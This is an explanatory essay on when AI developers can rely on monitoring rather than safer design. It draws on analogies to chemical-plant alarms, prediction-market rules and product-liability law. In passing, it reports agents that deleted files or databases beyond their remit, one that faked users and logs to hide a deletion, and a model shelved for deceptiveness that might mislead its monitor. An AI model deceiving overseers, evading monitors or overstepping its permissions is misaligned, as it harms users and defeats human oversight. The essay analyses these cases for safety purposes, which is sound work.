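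A design choice that works in one setting may also fail in another. Dyhrberg and colleagues found that allowing traders to change their orders tended to help in developed markets but do harm in emerging ones, possibly because supervision is weaker there. Similarly, a permission that is safe for an AI assistant inside a company, where colleagues would notice a mistake, could be unsafe in a public product.

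Attackers can undo some measures, as they have with unlearning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were much more resistant, but the researchers tested them only up to a certain amount of retraining, and a well-funded group could try more. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because attackers can work on their own copy for as long as they like and the developer can't take it back.

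People can also commit the same abuse elsewhere. A campaign worker whom Kalshi turns away can try Polymarket, where only a code identifies each account. NPR earlier found staffers who made thousands of dollars there and on a smaller rival, PredictIt, by using their campaigns' private polls. If a design measure stops 80 percent of attempts and half of the people it stops succeed elsewhere, it prevents 40 percent of the harm, although the company will record 80 percent of attempts as stopped. The same problem arises when a chatbot refuses a request that an open-weight model will answer.

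The same weakness can return in a new product. After LIBOR, some firms offered new benchmarks that again included the risk of lending to banks. The benchmarks' administrators and auditors certified that they met international standards, but in July 2023 the body that had written those standards disagreed. The new benchmarks relied on markets with too little trading, which had also been the problem with LIBOR.

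## When monitoring can make up for a design flaw and when it cannot

Design measures can fail too, so a developer who knows about a flaw has to decide how much of the danger to remove before release and how much to leave to monitoring. A simple formula helps to compare the two. It is a rough model made for this comparison and doesn't come from any of the studies discussed so far:

R = N × q × H × (1 − c × s)

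R is the residual harm in a year, the harm that remains after design measures and monitoring have done their work. The other terms are:

- N, the number of times people use the product
- q, the average number of dangerous events per use
- H, the average harm of such an event if nobody steps in
- c, the catch rate, here the share of dangerous events caught
- s, the share of an event's harm that a catch prevents

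Without monitoring, the total harm is N × q × H. With monitoring, the share of events that is missed, 1 − c, does its full harm, while the share that is caught, c, still does a fraction 1 − s of its harm. The fraction of the total harm that remains is therefore (1 − c) + c × (1 − s), which simplifies to 1 − c × s.

Suppose a product causes 100 dangerous events a year, and each does one unit of harm:

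| | Events | Caught (c) | Harm prevented by a catch (s) | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 100 | 15% | 100% | 85 |
| Excellent but late monitoring | 100 | 99% | 50% | 50.5 |
| Safer design with good monitoring | 10 | 90% | 100% | 1 |

The weak monitor's 15 percent is close to the lower estimate for insider trading before takeovers. The late monitor catches 99 percent of events, but only after half the harm from each has happened, so catching the last 1 percent would only bring the total harm down to 50. The safer design leads to less harm even though its monitor misses 10 percent of events.

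If people will tolerate a harm of at most T a year, rearranging the formula shows how good the monitoring has to be:

c × s ≥ 1 − T / (N × q × H)

For T = 10, monitoring has to prevent 90 percent of the harm. Neither c nor s can exceed 100 percent, so each has to be at least 90 percent. A developer can therefore sometimes rule out monitoring as a substitute without knowing the catch rate. If a catch typically prevents 70 percent of the harm, even a perfect detector would prevent only about 70 percent overall.

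The requirement gets stricter as use of the product grows. If use grows tenfold and T stays the same, the required share rises from 90 to 99 percent. A monitor that was just good enough at launch would let through ten times the tolerated harm.

In this arithmetic, a design measure that prevents 90 percent of events reduces R by the same amount as a monitor that prevents 90 percent of the harm. But a developer can check before release whether an agent can delete a customer's files, whereas c depends on what users, attackers and reviewers do afterwards.

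The formula also assumes that missed events are no worse than caught ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90 clumsy fraudsters who would each have stolen $1,000 and misses ten skilled ones who each steal $10,000. It catches 90 percent of the fraudsters but prevents less than half of the losses. But monitoring can also help through deterrence, which appears in the formula as a lower q and isn't captured by c or s.

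### What chemical plants assume about alarms

Chemical engineers have long had to estimate c × s because plants rely on people responding to alarms. Their safety analyses typically assume that an operator responds correctly 90 percent of the time, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). That figure applies only if the required action is simple and well documented and the signs that it is needed are clear.

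*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a conference paper, recommends assuming a failure rate of at least 50 percent when nobody has shown that the alarm system works well. In its example calculations, the hardware alone fails 2.4 to 4.5 percent of the time, so even a perfect operator couldn't prevent 99 percent of accidents. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies don't count on alarms to reduce risk at all, while others assume that alarms reduce it by a factor of up to 100. A factor of 100 would mean preventing 99 percent of accidents, which the hardware in the conference paper's examples is too unreliable to achieve.

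With 100 dangerous events a year, these assumptions leave ten under good conditions and 50 or more under doubtful ones. The conference paper concludes that an operator's response "should never be the last line of defense" against significant harm. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty level sensor kept an alarm from sounding while a tank overfilled. A separate safety switch should have raised another alarm and shut off the flow, but it also failed. The overflow and fire cost about £1 billion.

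Unlike people who review AI alerts, plant operators monitor equipment that doesn't try to deceive them. They also get better alarms. AIChE reports that a false-alarm rate of 25 percent is enough for operators to stop relying on the system. In the earlier example of a monitor looking for rare harmful conversations, 99 percent of alerts were false. Reviewers whose whole job is sorting alerts will tolerate more false ones than an operator who has a plant to run, but it still seems optimistic to assume they will tolerate 90 percent. We can infer little about automatic blocking from these figures because it doesn't depend on anyone's patience.

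### When a catch comes too late

If the harm happens before anyone can act, s is close to zero and the catch rate hardly matters. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90 percent of the files, and stopping it after a minute would have saved about 40 percent. A reviewer would barely have had time to open an alert about another agent, which wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

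*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards fail, points out that automatic limits can take effect before anyone understands what is going wrong. For example, an agent that had to stop after deleting 100 files would have lost its user 100 files instead of 48,000. But the developer has to build in that limit beforehand, so it is partly a design measure.

Speed matters less when someone can undo the damage. With a complete backup, s can be close to 100 percent even if the agent finished deleting an hour ago. But a backup doesn't help with a leaked medical record, because whoever read it still knows what it says. Backups also only help if someone made them and kept them where the agent couldn't delete them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server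 and reportedly erased months of work on a finished season.

A catch can even make things worse, in which case s is negative. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient out of bed may drop the patient. A monitor can't help with such robots until their developers have designed a safe way for them to stop.

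An early response can still be the wrong one. For OpenAI's ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, s was zero or close to it.

### When the monitor misses too much

Some kinds of misuse also lower c because the harmful request looks just like a harmless one. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lead people to a fake website or a malicious attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the AI model that writes it isn't given the website. Suppose a service writes 1,000 phishing emails and 99,000 legitimate ones, and nothing in the text separates them. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the phishing emails will then also flag about 90 percent of the legitimate ones, or 89,100 emails. Changing the threshold doesn't help, so the monitor needs other information, such as what else the account has been doing.

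Open-weight models lower c as well, because the developer's monitor doesn't cover what people do with their own copies. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that when such a model runs on a rented server, the hosting company still receives usage data. Monitoring becomes nearly impossible when the model runs on private hardware.

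Finding a flaw also doesn't lead to a fix if the developer can't withdraw the product. If a hosted model causes 100 units of harm a year and the developer corrects it after six months, it causes 50 units in total. With downloaded copies, people who exploit the flaw on purpose will keep the old version, and q doesn't fall for as long as they find that version useful.

The catch rate can also fall over time as violators adapt. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of 100 attempts, and then half the attackers learn a trick that gets past it 95 percent of the time. The monitor now misses 47.5 attempts by attackers who know the trick and five by those who don't. Residual harm rises from 10 missed attempts to 52.5, but the monitor's score on an old test set stays the same. The developer can raise c again by updating the monitor, but only after noticing the trick.

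Finally, c depends on the number of alerts. In the service described at the beginning, the staff could read only half the alerts and missed 60 of 100 violations. If traffic doubles and the staff doesn't grow, there are 200 violations, and the staff can read only a quarter of the alerts, which have also doubled. They still catch 40 violations but now miss 160, so doubling the traffic nearly triples the harm.

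### When the average misleads

R is an average, so minimising it makes sense for harms that are frequent and individually bearable, but it is a poor guide when a single event would be intolerable.

Suppose that without monitoring, a product would contribute to an average of one disaster every ten years, and that monitoring prevents 90 percent of them. The average falls to one disaster per century. If disasters strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is still about 10 percent, and if ten companies release similar products, the chance is about 63 percent. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether the disaster is a day without online banking or an epidemic.

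The rarity of disasters also makes c hard to estimate. By the same 3/*n* rule as for audits, showing that a monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous events requires about 3,000 realistic events with no misses. Real disasters are much too rare to provide that many.

The average can also hide events that come all at once. Suppose a flaw would cause 1,000 dangerous events a year, spread evenly. If staff catch one in the first week and the developer fixes the flaw a week later, about 40 happen before the fix. If a faulty update triggers all 1,000 within an hour, they are over before anyone has started on the fix. The main advantage of correcting an AI system is that one catch can protect every later user, and that advantage is lost when all the events happen before the fix.

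Simultaneous events also overload the people who respond. AIChE says a single disruption at a plant, such as a power failure, can set off a flood of alarms. Temporarily suppressing the low-priority alarms cuts the number by about 80 percent if someone has set the priorities correctly. An AI company could also suppress low-priority alerts, but if one flaw affects thousands of its customers, all the alerts may be urgent.

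### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring can make up for a design flaw when each event does little harm, somebody will notice it, and that person can quickly remedy the harm. When H is small, c × s doesn't need to be very high. Visibility raises c, and a quick remedy raises s.

Suppose an AI assistant schedules a million meetings a month and puts one in 1,000 in the wrong time zone. Each mistake wastes 30 minutes if nobody notices, so the 1,000 mistakes would waste 500 hours. Now suppose users spot 90 percent of the mistakes on their calendars before the meeting and need one minute to correct each. Then c is 90 percent, s is 29/30, and monitoring by the users prevents 87 percent of the harm. The remaining harm is 65 hours across a million meetings, which most people would accept in return for the time the assistant saves. The developer should still fix the time zone errors, but she doesn't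 have to delay the release to do so.

It helps that the person who sees the mistake is also the person it hurts. The Australian assistant's gym cancellation was also a small scheduling error, but it hurt a stranger who couldn't see what the assistant was doing or undo the cancellation.

Developers can create these favourable conditions. A recycle bin makes deletion reversible, a spending limit caps H, and a delay before an email goes out gives the sender time to notice a wrong address. Ng and colleagues suggest that the software around an agent could require proof that a change to a database can be reversed within ten minutes. If someone reliably noticed and reversed bad changes, s would be high even for an agent that works faster than anyone can follow. Creating such conditions is often a better use of design effort than trying to prevent every mistake, and it makes monitoring worthwhile.

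### Real use shows what tests miss

People who favour relying on monitoring argue that nobody can find every flaw before release, but they don't usually argue that developers should leave known flaws in place. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, write that many of AI's possible harms can't be reliably anticipated before release. Giving a model high-school exam questions won't show what happens when it interacts with another AI system or when someone connects it to a web browser. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, whose working conditions may differ from test conditions.

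Experience in other industries seems to support this view. Stein and Dunlop point to the US drug regulator, which monitors medicines after approval, and to transport safety boards, whose investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Regulators have started to apply the idea to AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explicitly call for monitoring after release.

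This is a strong argument for monitoring as a way to discover flaws. Real use corrects the developer's guesses about q and H in the formula. But a developer who already knows about a flaw has less to discover. The transport example also supports redesign more than interception. Accident investigators find the cause of a crash after it happens, so that manufacturers and operators can remove that cause. Stein and Dunlop themselves say that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions.

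Fixing a design can reduce harm more than a high catch rate does. Suppose a product would cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over a year, without monitoring, and a monitor catches and stops only 15 percent of it. After three months, the developer uses what the monitor caught to change the design, which prevents 90 percent of later events. The product causes 21.25 units of harm before the change and 6.375 after it, or about 28 in total. A monitor that stops 70 percent of the harm all year but never leads to a fix would leave 30 units.

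Developers can also estimate before release how much they haven't tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method that uses the rare cases in a sample to estimate how much lies outside it. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 requests from a small trial into types, and 300 of the types occur only once. Then about 3 percent of future requests will probably be of a type that never came up in the trial. The estimate doesn't identify these requests, so the developer still needs monitoring, but if 3 percent is too much, she can extend the trial or restrict what the product does. According to the paper, a monitor for changes in the data may also correctly report no change while rare, poorly tested situations cause most of the failures.

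### Safety depends on context

Another argument is that no one can judge a model's safety without knowing where and how people use it. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model can refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write emails, so defences against misuse mostly have to be outside the model. It also argues that looking for misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may already know that an attack has happened.

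In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) extends the argument to unintended harm. One hiring tool ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, because it had learned from past hiring decisions and the employer used it without proper oversight. Terren wants governance to track what happens after release and respond to new risks as they appear.

The phishing example shows that some dangers have no acceptable fix inside the model. However, waiting to review a whole account raises c but lowers s, because by the time an analyst can identify an attack, the victims have received the emails. A ban may still protect the next victims, so this kind of monitoring is useful against repeat offenders but much less so against someone who needs to succeed only once. The essay also concedes that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring works. Its preferred defences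 against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which protect people no matter who or what wrote the email.

How well monitoring works also depends on the organization using the system. Terren contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that has little capacity for oversight. Both may use the same AI tool, but c and s will be far lower at the small platform. A developer who sells to both can't base a safety claim on the multinational's oversight.

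Ng and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the argument with their "runtime contract," which the software around an agent enforces. They collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models, from 2016 to January 2026. In one, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide it. They judged that such software could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and reduced the harm in another 11. Only one incident was mainly due to the model's own goals.

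Those numbers may be too favourable, because the researchers knew how each incident had unfolded when they decided what would have stopped it. They describe the survey as evidence of a pattern and not as proof about each case. The larger problem for anyone who wants to cite it in favour of monitoring is what "runtime" includes. For a coding agent, Ng and colleagues propose these layers:

1. an isolated environment with no network access
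2. a list of permitted commands, with human approval for risky ones such as deleting files
3. a limit on which folders the agent can change
4. a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns, such as reading a password and then writing to a file
5. automatic reversal after an alert, with a person called in

Before the agent starts, the isolation, the command list and the folder limit already restrict what it can do, so they count as design-time safety in the sense used here. Only the pattern monitor has to recognise a violation in progress. The survey is good evidence that developers should design the whole system and not just train the model, but it doesn't show how many of the 40 incidents a monitor could have prevented without the fixed limits. Ng and colleagues agree that the important distinction is whether a safeguard acts before or after the side effects. Their proposal excludes malicious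 use of open-weight models.

### Society can adapt

The remaining argument concerns measures beyond the developer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on controlling them. They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" with resilience at its centre. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

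The essay's main example is computer security. When the internet let malicious programs spread between computers, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported weaknesses, and got better at distributing fixes. Automated tools that find weaknesses far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological attacks, the essay recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

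Resilience is a good answer to one of the hardest conditions for monitoring, when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. There, c may be zero, but a hospital with well-protected systems suffers less from an attack whatever model the attacker used. In the formula, resilience lowers H. It works just as well if the monitor catches nothing, so it isn't an argument for relying on monitoring.

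How much a developer can count on society's defences depends on whether they are in place when the product is released. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers, unlike businesses, don't face a slow process of adopting new technology. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They recall that when the first internet attacks spread, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. For a product released this year, the relevant harm (H) is what it could do to hospitals with the protection they have now.

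## When a product should not be released

If neither a better design nor monitoring can bring the harm down to a tolerable level, the developer can still decide not to release the product. US law has long required exchanges to make this decision about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the result of an election. An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must also run surveillance to prevent manipulation. *Prediction Markets*, a March 2026 notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, describes these as separate duties. An exchange therefore can't legally list a contract that is easy to manipulate, even if its surveillance is good.

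Deciding whether a contract passes takes judgement. For an event contract, the decision depends mostly on who can influence the event, what that would cost them, and where the exchange gets the result. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), CFTC staff expect an exchange to name its data source and assess how well it resists manipulation.

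The exchange applies the test itself by certifying that a new contract complies with the law, and the CFTC has to receive the certificate only one business day before trading starts. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, or more than six per working day, compared with about five a year between 2006 and 2020.

### Contracts that one person can decide

In March 2026 the CFTC's staff also advised exchanges on which contracts might fail the test. *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes their examples, which include contracts that pay out on a player's injury, a fight or a referee's decision. One person or a small group can bring about such a result. The staff had fewer concerns about contracts on the combined performance of many people over a long period, because anyone who tried to manipulate the result would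 usually face a real cost or a substantial risk of getting caught. Registered exchanges weren't offering contracts on injuries, fights or refereeing at the time, so they had little to give up.

The examples left out a more popular kind of bet, on how many points one player will score. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) interpreted the advice as a signal to avoid these bets too. But in June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, a proposed rule, counted it in a contract's favour if the contract was based on a player's statistics over a whole game. The CFTC reasoned that no single act decides such a total, and that a player who tried to distort it would play oddly enough to be detected.

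The case of Jontay Porter, a basketball player with the Toronto Raptors, supports only half of this reasoning. In March 2024 he left a game after about three minutes, saying he felt ill. A bettor who knew of the plan had bet $80,000 that Porter's totals would stay low. The sportsbook found the bet suspicious and froze it, and the league later banned Porter for life. Surveillance caught the scheme, but Porter had been able to decide the bet just by leaving the court.

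### From a flat ban to case-by-case judgement

In 2010 Congress allowed the CFTC to bar event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC rule banned all such contracts outright. In practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the agency still examined whether the contracts it reviewed were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal would replace the ban with this case-by-case approach.

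The new rule is final but not yet in force. The CFTC approved it on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026), and it takes effect 60 days after official publication. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves one of the listed subjects and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract "involves" a subject only if an event within that activity determines the payout. By the proposal's reasoning, a contract on touchdowns involves gaming, but one on attendance at the same game doesn't, because ticket buyers determine attendance.

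The June proposal separates two kinds of risk for the public interest decision. Some risks come from the contract itself and remain however well the exchange enforces its rules. Others depend on whether the exchange can, for example, keep likely insiders out and check customers' identities.

A contract on where a military attack will take place has risks that enforcement can't remove. The people who know the answer are forbidden to trade on it. A foreign intelligence service could bribe them for it, and the attackers could buy "no" contracts to make an attack look unlikely. Someone might commit an act of violence to collect a payout. An exchange that identified the leaker a week later couldn't make the information secret again. The CFTC considered contracts on war, terrorism and assassination "highly likely" to fail.

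For most sports contracts, the proposal relies on both design and monitoring. Many people contribute to the result of a match, so no single person can easily fix it, and monitoring has to deal only with the remaining risk. Safety engineers also put design before monitoring. Another reason to allow a contract, under the proposal, is that a ban would only push traders to less regulated foreign markets.

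Reviewing contracts case by case allows useful ones that a flat ban would block, but it works only if the regulator acts. By June 2026 the CFTC's current leadership had opened no such reviews. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) cites a report that under the final rule a review must start within ten days of a contract's listing and can take up to 90 days. A contract on next week's events could pay out before the review ends, unless the exchange suspends trading. In January 2025 one exchange refused the CFTC's request to suspend trading.

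### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI no matter how closely the developer monitors them. Since February 2025, companies may not offer AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The law also bans AI that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.

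For uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, Article 9 sets an order of measures much like the one in *System Safety*. The developer must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and then inform and train the people who use the system. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Monitoring after release is a separate duty, as it is for exchanges.

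These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices. The bans were already in force when the Commission made this proposal.

In the United States, the main pressure to choose a safer design comes from lawsuits after someone has been hurt. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a legal summary that many courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. It adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

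The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in 1998 in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A 16-inch tyre had exploded after a mechanic mounted it on a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of a worker thrown into the air. The manufacturer still lost, because it could have used a stronger design for the tyre's inner edge, as some competitors already did. Some states, however, still give weight to an older rule, from 1965, that treats a product as safe if it carries a warning that would make it safe when followed.

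Courts have said much less about monitoring. By the reasoning of the tyre case, it shouldn't excuse a developer who could have removed the danger at a reasonable price. Suppose a flaw would cause $20 million of harm a year, and monitoring would cut that to $10 million. A redesign costing $3 million a year would prevent 90 percent of the harmful events, so with the same monitoring the harm would fall to $1 million. A developer who skipped the redesign would save $3 million a year and cause $9 million more harm to other people. If no reasonable redesign existed, monitoring would be a much better defence. A court might treat a classifier that automatically blocks dangerous answers as part of the design.

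Courts have not settled whether an AI service counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot character. The judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

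EU law will be clearer under a new product liability directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after the sale, for instance through updates, can be liable for defects that arise later. A developer who learns of a flaw through monitoring and doesn't fix it would have trouble arguing that the product was safe when it was released.

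### The companies' own stopping rules

The leading AI companies have also written rules for when they won't release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for any model that reaches a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI itself. The safeguards have to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has comparable thresholds. Once a model reaches one, a company governance body has to accept a written safety case before general release.

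Anthropic used to have the firmest stopping rule. From 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it had concluded that pausing would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. The new version relies more on published risk reports. TIME reported that Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

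Monitoring can count as a safeguard under all three policies, so a company may release a model with dangerous abilities if it considers its monitoring good enough. Judging that requires knowing what share of harmful cases the monitoring catches, a figure that no developer seems to have published. The policies also deal mainly with disasters, so a chatbot that harms one child at a time could stay below every threshold.

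### Two decisions

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed The Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

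OpenAI's agent monitor might not have made the model safe to release, because a model that deceives its users may also mislead the monitor, and the monitor can't always step in before the agent acts. Holding the model back caused only a short delay, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered far better at hacking than earlier ones. The organisations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

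How much danger this averted is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given the selected organisations about two months to repair their software, and Anthropic the same time to prepare a safer version.

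### A test with three outcomes

After making every reasonable design change, a developer can check any known weakness against the conditions under which monitoring fails, and then decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the product.

1. Suppose the monitor catches nothing. If the total harm would still be tolerable, and so would the worst single event, release the product.
2. If only the total is too high, check whether monitoring would prevent enough of it. The monitor has to cover the places where people use the product and be able to tell violations from ordinary use. Someone must have the time, the authority and a remedy that works, and the developer must be able to repair or withdraw the product. If there is good evidence for all of this, release it with monitoring.
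3. Otherwise, look for a limit that would let the product pass one of the first two steps, such as fewer users, narrower permissions or a delay before risky actions. If the developer can enforce that limit, release a restricted version.
4. If there is no such limit, withhold the product until the design, the monitoring or the outside world has changed.

In the second step, the developer should use the lowest catch rate that fits the evidence. Suppose an AI agent makes a million payments a month, and one in 10,000 goes to a fraudster, at an average loss of $200. That comes to $20,000 a month. If the company will tolerate $5,000, monitoring has to prevent 75 percent of the loss. The company plants 20 fraudulent payments as a test, and the monitor stops 16 of them, or 80 percent. Because the test had only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58 percent, which would leave a loss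 of $8,400 a month.

The company could plant more test cases, or it could limit the agent to payments of $50 or less. If the average loss then falls to $40 and the number of frauds stays the same, losses total $4,000 a month even if the monitor catches nothing, so the restricted agent passes at the first step.

The result depends heavily on how much harm counts as tolerable, and the developer isn't always the right person to decide that. A company can accept losses of its own, but it has much less right to accept them on behalf of people who never chose to use the product, such as the stranger who lost a place in the gym class.

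### An event contract that one person settles

In October 2025, people could bet on Kalshi and Polymarket on which words would come up in the quarterly earnings call of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. About $84,000 was at stake. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets and read out the words that had not yet come up: "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3." He seems to have done it as a joke, but he showed that he could settle the bets just by saying a few words.

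If someone in his position wanted to profit, a friend could place the bets. The trading records wouldn't show the friendship, just as they didn't show Tyler Loudon's marriage. The exchange could hold back winnings for a few weeks so that the harm could be reversed if investigators found the link. It could also cap each bet at a small sum, but several friends could still bet. The CFTC's new reporting rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This should help investigators find insiders, but it won't prevent anyone from saying the word.

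The exchange should not list this contract, even though the sums are small, because it is as easy to manipulate as a contract can be and the listing rule doesn't exempt small contracts. A contract on the company's revenue would give investors more useful information and be much harder to manipulate.

Other decisions by one person are harder to judge. A president who pardons someone to win a bet would face political consequences, so few presidents would change the decision itself for money. But moving the announcement from Friday to Monday would have almost no consequences. A contract on whether the pardon will come this year is therefore safer than one on whether it will come this week. Advisers who know the plan could still trade on either, so even the safer contract would need strict limits on who may trade and how much.

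### An open-weight model that is good at hacking

Suppose a developer wants to publish the files of a model that can break into poorly protected hospital systems. A single attack could shut down an emergency department, so the model fails the first step. It also fails the second, because the developer can't monitor or recall other people's copies. Filtering the training data is less promising here than for biology, since a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

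The developer should withhold the model's files and offer the model as a hosted service, which it can monitor and withdraw. At first it should give only a limited group access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Whether a product should be released can change with time. Suppose the owners of vulnerable systems fix 10 percent of the remaining weaknesses each month. After six months, 53 percent would be left, so releasing the files then would do about half as much damage as releasing them now. If an equally capable model is already available to download, releasing another adds even less danger. The developer would need to test that the two are equal, because a model that scores slightly higher on a hacking test can enable a new group of attackers to succeed.

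This delay has drawbacks for defenders. A small hospital that can't send its code to an outside company may need a model that runs on its own computers. The developer could supply such customers under contract, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

### A companion chatbot for children

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner and is designed for long, personal conversations. Some of the harm it could do to a child, such as self-harm, is irreversible, so the chatbot can't pass the first step. Monitoring could help when a child openly states suicidal intent, if an adult receives the alert in time. But in the Raine case, the system allegedly raised hundreds of alerts that no one answered.

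Other harms may not trigger an alert. A child may spend five hours a night with the chatbot and stop seeing friends, even though each conversation is cheerful and harmless on its own. The developer could measure the hours, but a built-in time limit would do more good.

An AI companion that exploits children's trust to keep them online could also be banned under the EU's AI Act if it is likely to cause significant harm. Warnings are of little use, because a ten-year-old can't be expected to weigh them.

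The strongest argument for release is that some lonely people find such chatbots helpful. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But the students were adults who had chosen to use the app, and the study had no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about children. It is a reason to run a small trial with parents' consent and clinical supervision, but not to release the product to millions.

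A company should therefore not release a general companion for children yet. It could release a narrower product, such as a reading tutor that has no invented personality, discusses only the book, ends each session after 30 minutes and directs a distressed child to an adult. Character.AI, the company in the Florida case, made a similar choice in November 2025, when it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 and kept other features. An age limit like this works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

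### The costs of withholding

Withholding a useful product also does harm, so the right comparison is between releasing it and what people would do without it. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to wait for a model that might have found weaknesses in their software. A robotaxi that sometimes crashes can save lives if it replaces drivers who crash more often, and a developer who looks only at its crashes would wrongly withhold it.

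This objection is a good reason to prefer restricting a product over withholding it, and to set a date for reviewing either decision. It is weaker when the people who benefit aren't the ones at risk, or when a safer version is only weeks away. It also applies more to the whole product than to the flaw, since customers gain a lot from an assistant that books gym classes but nothing from its ability to cancel other people's bookings.

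### What if rivals release anyway?

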